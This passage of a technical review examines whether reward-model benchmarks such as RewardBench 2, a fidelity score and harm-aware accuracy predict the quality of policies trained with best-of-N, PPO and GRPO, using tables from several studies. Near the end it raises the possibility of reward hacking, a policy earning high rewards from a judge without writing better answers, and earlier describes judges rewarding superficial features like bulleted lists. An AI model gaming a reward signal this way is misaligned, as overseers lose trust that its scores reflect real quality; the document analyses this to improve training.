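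The choice of policy probably raised the 0.87 correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results. Malik and colleagues also tried generating answers with stronger models, but more of those models' 16 answers were already right, so the reward model's choice mattered less. They settled on a weaker model because it gave a clearer signal. A developer with a strong policy may therefore find that RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results less well than this correlation suggests.

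### The same reward models in PPO

Malik and colleagues then used 17 of their own reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before PPO, this policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. For each reward model, they report the best checkpoint across several settings.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, data that includes Tulu preferences | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
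| Tulu base, preferences deliberately reversed | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row span 19 points on RewardBench 2, but their policies span only 1.2. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.6. Two of the nine are the Tulu classifiers with matching settings, whose policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. Repeating a recipe can therefore produce most of the 1.2-point range, so the order of the nine policies means very little. In this experiment, a reward model had to be reasonably accurate to produce a good policy, but further gains in accuracy brought no visible benefit.

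The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at picking from 16 answers. But PPO with this model raised the policy's score only to 54.5, hardly better than before training. Malik and colleagues attribute this to its base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, because all three reward models built on it did badly with the Tulu policy. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap. A smaller mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used in PPO seems to explain the weaker results with Skywork data.

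The base model's large effect here is surprising, since Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B. The team tested only reward models that use the same tokenizer as the policy, which ruled out most other families. The evidence for their rule that the reward model and the policy should share a lineage therefore comes from three reward models from one other branch. A useful test would be to repeat the experiment with a Llama Instruct policy, which should reverse the result if the rule is right.

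The original RewardBench has the same problem. The five mismatched reward models have the five highest scores of the 17, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have chosen one of them. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the leading model. Gehrmann goes further and questions whether general reward-model benchmarks are useful at all, because the judgements a reward model has to make depend on the application and the organization that runs it.

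### How deliberately bad models inflate a correlation

The PPO experiment gives completely different correlations depending on which reward models it includes. These are calculated from the published scores.

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 14, without the three reversed models | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| 12 with a matching base and prompts | 0.93 | 0.88 |
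| 9 of those, without the three reversed models | 0.72 | −0.26 |

The correlation of 0.88 among the 12 matching reward models is weaker evidence that the benchmark predicts PPO results than its size suggests. Correlations depend on squared distances from the average, so extreme cases have a large effect. The policy that fell to 38.0 accounts for 83% of the squared variation in the 12 PPO results. Its reward model scored 6.1, far worse than guessing, and could be ruled out without a benchmark. Among nine of the other models, the correlation is −0.26, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.49, so the relationship could be positive or negative.

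For best-of-16 sampling, the correlation holds up much better when the reversed models are left out. It falls but stays clearly positive, with an interval of about 0.20 to 0.88 for the 14 remaining models. RewardBench 2 therefore seems useful for choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling, even among reasonable candidates.

Frick and colleagues chose reward models from near the top of RewardBench because these would be the hardest to tell apart. They found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the results of training, which suggests that score differences near the top were a poor basis for choosing a reward model. Small, noisy differences dominate in such a narrow range, however, so RewardBench might still separate a good reward model from a terrible one.

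### Two judges with the same scores and different results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper contrast between two generative judges. Qwen3-14B is a general language model, while RRM-32B was trained specifically to reason about and compare answers. The table shows their accuracy on three benchmarks and how often they gave a wrong reason for a correct verdict.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reason, RRM-32B |
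|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE, human votes | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

Lai and colleagues' RewardBench 2 scores aren't comparable with official ones. The researchers left out the Ties subset and split every other item into three pairs, each with the right answer and one wrong answer. Splitting the items this way makes the test much easier.

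The team then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The judge compared every new answer with a reference answer from another model and gave a reward of 1 for a win and −1 otherwise. The rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge also kept improving on outside tests, but the average test score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Lai and colleagues trace the difference to the judges' reasons for their choices. In their example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The better answer is kinder and also happens to contain a bulleted list. A judge that chooses it because of the list is marked correct on a benchmark, but in training it would reward the policy for adding lists to every answer.

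To measure this, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation contained the same main reason. They combine the two results in a fidelity score:

fidelity = accuracy · (1 − share of correct verdicts with a wrong reason)

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B have almost equal accuracies on HelpSteer3 (74.1 and 74.7), but Qwen3-14B scores 74.1 · 0.60 = 44.5 on the measure and RRM-32B scores 74.7 · 0.41 = 30.6. The measure depends heavily on Gemini. On a sample of 53 explanations, Gemini's decisions agreed well with those of human checkers (an F1 of 0.90). But a judge can have a good reason that differs from the reference, and Gemini does best on the test, as expected, because it wrote the explanations.

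### Training judges to give the right reason

The proposed remedy is also called R-Align. It rewards a judge only if the verdict is correct and the explanation matches the reference, whereas the usual method rewards every correct verdict. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks the explanations during training because Gemini would cost too much. The last column shows the average score on eight tests for Qwen3-8B policies trained with each judge. The policy scored 53.9 before training.

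| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy | Wrong reason | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 72.9 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

When the 14B judge was rewarded only for its verdicts, it became more accurate on HelpSteer3 but gave worse reasons. R-Align improved both, and policies trained with it scored 2.1 and 2.3 points higher than those trained with the verdict-only judges. The gains were largest on WildBench and Arena-Hard, which are graded by language models. The 8B version did worse than its verdict-only counterpart on two of the eight tests, by more than 3 points each. The results don't include repeated training runs, so a two-point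 gain is promising but uncertain, even though it appears at both sizes.

Lai and colleagues report that fidelity on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality, compared with 0.37 for accuracy. They appear to have calculated these figures from seven policies, the six in the table and one trained with RRM-32B. The paper shows the RRM-32B policy's results only in a graph, but all six published correlations fit a score of about 54.8 for that policy. This is slightly above the starting score, so the team may have used a checkpoint from before the worst of the collapse.

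Without RRM-32B, the correlation on HelpSteer3 would be 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. On RewardBench 2 it would be 0.81 and 0.66. Accuracy therefore appears to be a poor predictor mostly because of this one judge. RRM-32B still matters, because its accuracy did not predict what would happen in training, but the evidence that fidelity is the better predictor is much weaker among the other six judges.

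### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Classifiers give no reasons, yet two classifiers with equal accuracy can also produce different policies. One cause is how far apart their scores are. Consider a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible answer to a prompt. Raising an answer's logit makes the answer more likely. Policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, changes the logit of answer y at the rate

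π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and the average is over the policy's own answers. If every answer gets nearly the same score, the bracket is close to zero and the policy barely changes.

This invented example has four answers, each with a probability of 25%. The last row shows how fast the true reward rises at the start of training, compared with training on the true rewards.

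| | True reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Answer 2 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| Answer 3 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| Answer 4 | 0.0 | 0.45 | 0.0 |
| Pairs in the right order | – | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Initial speed of improvement | 100% | 10% | 92% |

The policy improves about nine times as fast with reward model B, which ranks one pair wrongly, as with reward model A, which has perfect accuracy. Razin and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), they showed that a reward model that gives similar scores to different responses to the same prompt leaves the policy with a nearly flat objective, which slows training however accurate the scores are.

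In the example, multiplying A's distances from its average by ten would solve the problem. Some training methods do something similar automatically. GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO, compares several answers to the same prompt and usually divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. But rescaling doesn't help when the scores are identical, and it amplifies noise when they are nearly identical.

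The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model might easily separate a good answer from a terrible one but give almost the same score to everything a strong policy writes. A benchmark with answers from many different models can't reveal this. A developer can check for this before training by having the policy write several answers to each prompt and measuring the spread of their scores.

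### Mistakes that don't hurt training

Accuracy also counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen and colleagues questioned accuracy as a measure of reward models. Shang and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy often correlated poorly with results after RLHF. Their explanation is that some of a reward model's mistakes harm the policy, some make no difference and a few help.

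Two kinds of mistake are usually harmless. If a bad answer gets the wrong score but still scores below the policy's average, training makes the answer less likely. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes also has little effect, because the formula above multiplies each change by the answer's probability.

A reward model's mistakes can sometimes help training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 but a probability of only 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 · 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.20 · 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer nearly all the time, so it rarely writes the best one and then learns very slowly. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre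 answer −1 as well, only the best answer would score above average, and the policy would move towards it directly.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start of training. The proof covers a simple policy with one prompt and exact gradients, but they saw similar behaviour when they trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B to obey two rules in each answer. When one rule was much easier for the model at the start, giving half marks for each rule could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both. When the rules were about equally easy, both kinds of reward tended to work.

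### Harm-aware accuracy

This analysis led the team to a modified measure called harm-aware accuracy. An item counts as right if

highest rejected score < max(chosen score, average score of the policy's own answers)

The invented items below show the difference from ordinary accuracy.

| Item | Chosen | Highest rejected | Policy's average | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
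| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | right | right |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | wrong | right |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 | wrong | wrong |

On item 2, the reward model prefers the wrong answer, but both answers score below the policy's average, so training would discourage both. On item 3, training would push the policy towards the wrong answer. A reward model's harm-aware accuracy can change with the policy, which is consistent with the PPO results with mismatched base models. However, the measure misses many mistakes when a reward model overrates everything the policy writes, because the policy's average score is then high and mistakes that fall below it count as right.

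Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy by training four language models, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with each of 13 reward models and repeating every run three times. They used ArmoRM's scores as the "true" rewards, both to grade the policies and to label the pairs. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with policy improvement than ordinary accuracy. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually gave up less of the possible improvement than choosing by ordinary accuracy. The results were similar on another dataset and when a GPT model judged the policies.

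The correlations were still weak: none exceeded 0.4 in the main experiment, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the consistency of the results across policies and datasets is better evidence for the new measure than any single result. The theory suggests giving less weight to answers that the policy rarely generates, but doing so brought no consistent benefit.

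### A small judge that trained a better policy

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the most accurate judge produced the worst trained policy. Each science question in the data comes with a list of weighted criteria. The judge estimates the probability that an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of these probabilities. Most of the judges are probes, which combine an unchanged Qwen3 model with a small linear classifier that reads its internal representation. GPT-4o labeled the classifier's training data.

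The team used GRPO to train the same 4B policy with each judge, and GPT-4o graded the trained policies' answers to 100 new questions. The accuracy column shows each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers. The measure is macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
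| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B judge that writes its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The 8B probe agreed with GPT-4o most often, but the policy trained with it scored 0.137 lower than the one trained with the 1.7B probe. The 8B judge that writes its verdicts had by far the lowest agreement and produced the second-best policy. Xie and colleagues fitted the probes for the training runs separately from those in the accuracy test, using fewer labelled answers. This probably matters little, since the 1.7B probe lost only a few hundredths of its agreement when they cut its training data to a tenth.

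They suggest that the rewards varied too little within each prompt. GRPO compared four answers to each question. In a sample of eight of these groups from late in training, the 8B probe gave nearly the same high reward to all four answers every time, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from. The 1.7B probe's rewards still varied. But a late sample can't show whether the 8B probe's rewards were flat from the start. The policy might instead have learned to get high rewards from the 8B probe without writing better answers, which would be reward hacking.

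The gap between the 1.7B and 8B probes is too large to attribute to the choice of test questions, but the 1.7B probe's lead of 0.055 over the 4B probe could be due to that choice. The intervals don't account for differences between training runs, and Xie and colleagues used one seed. Repeating the runs with several seeds and recording the spread of rewards from the first step would show whether the 8B probe is reliably worse and which explanation is right.
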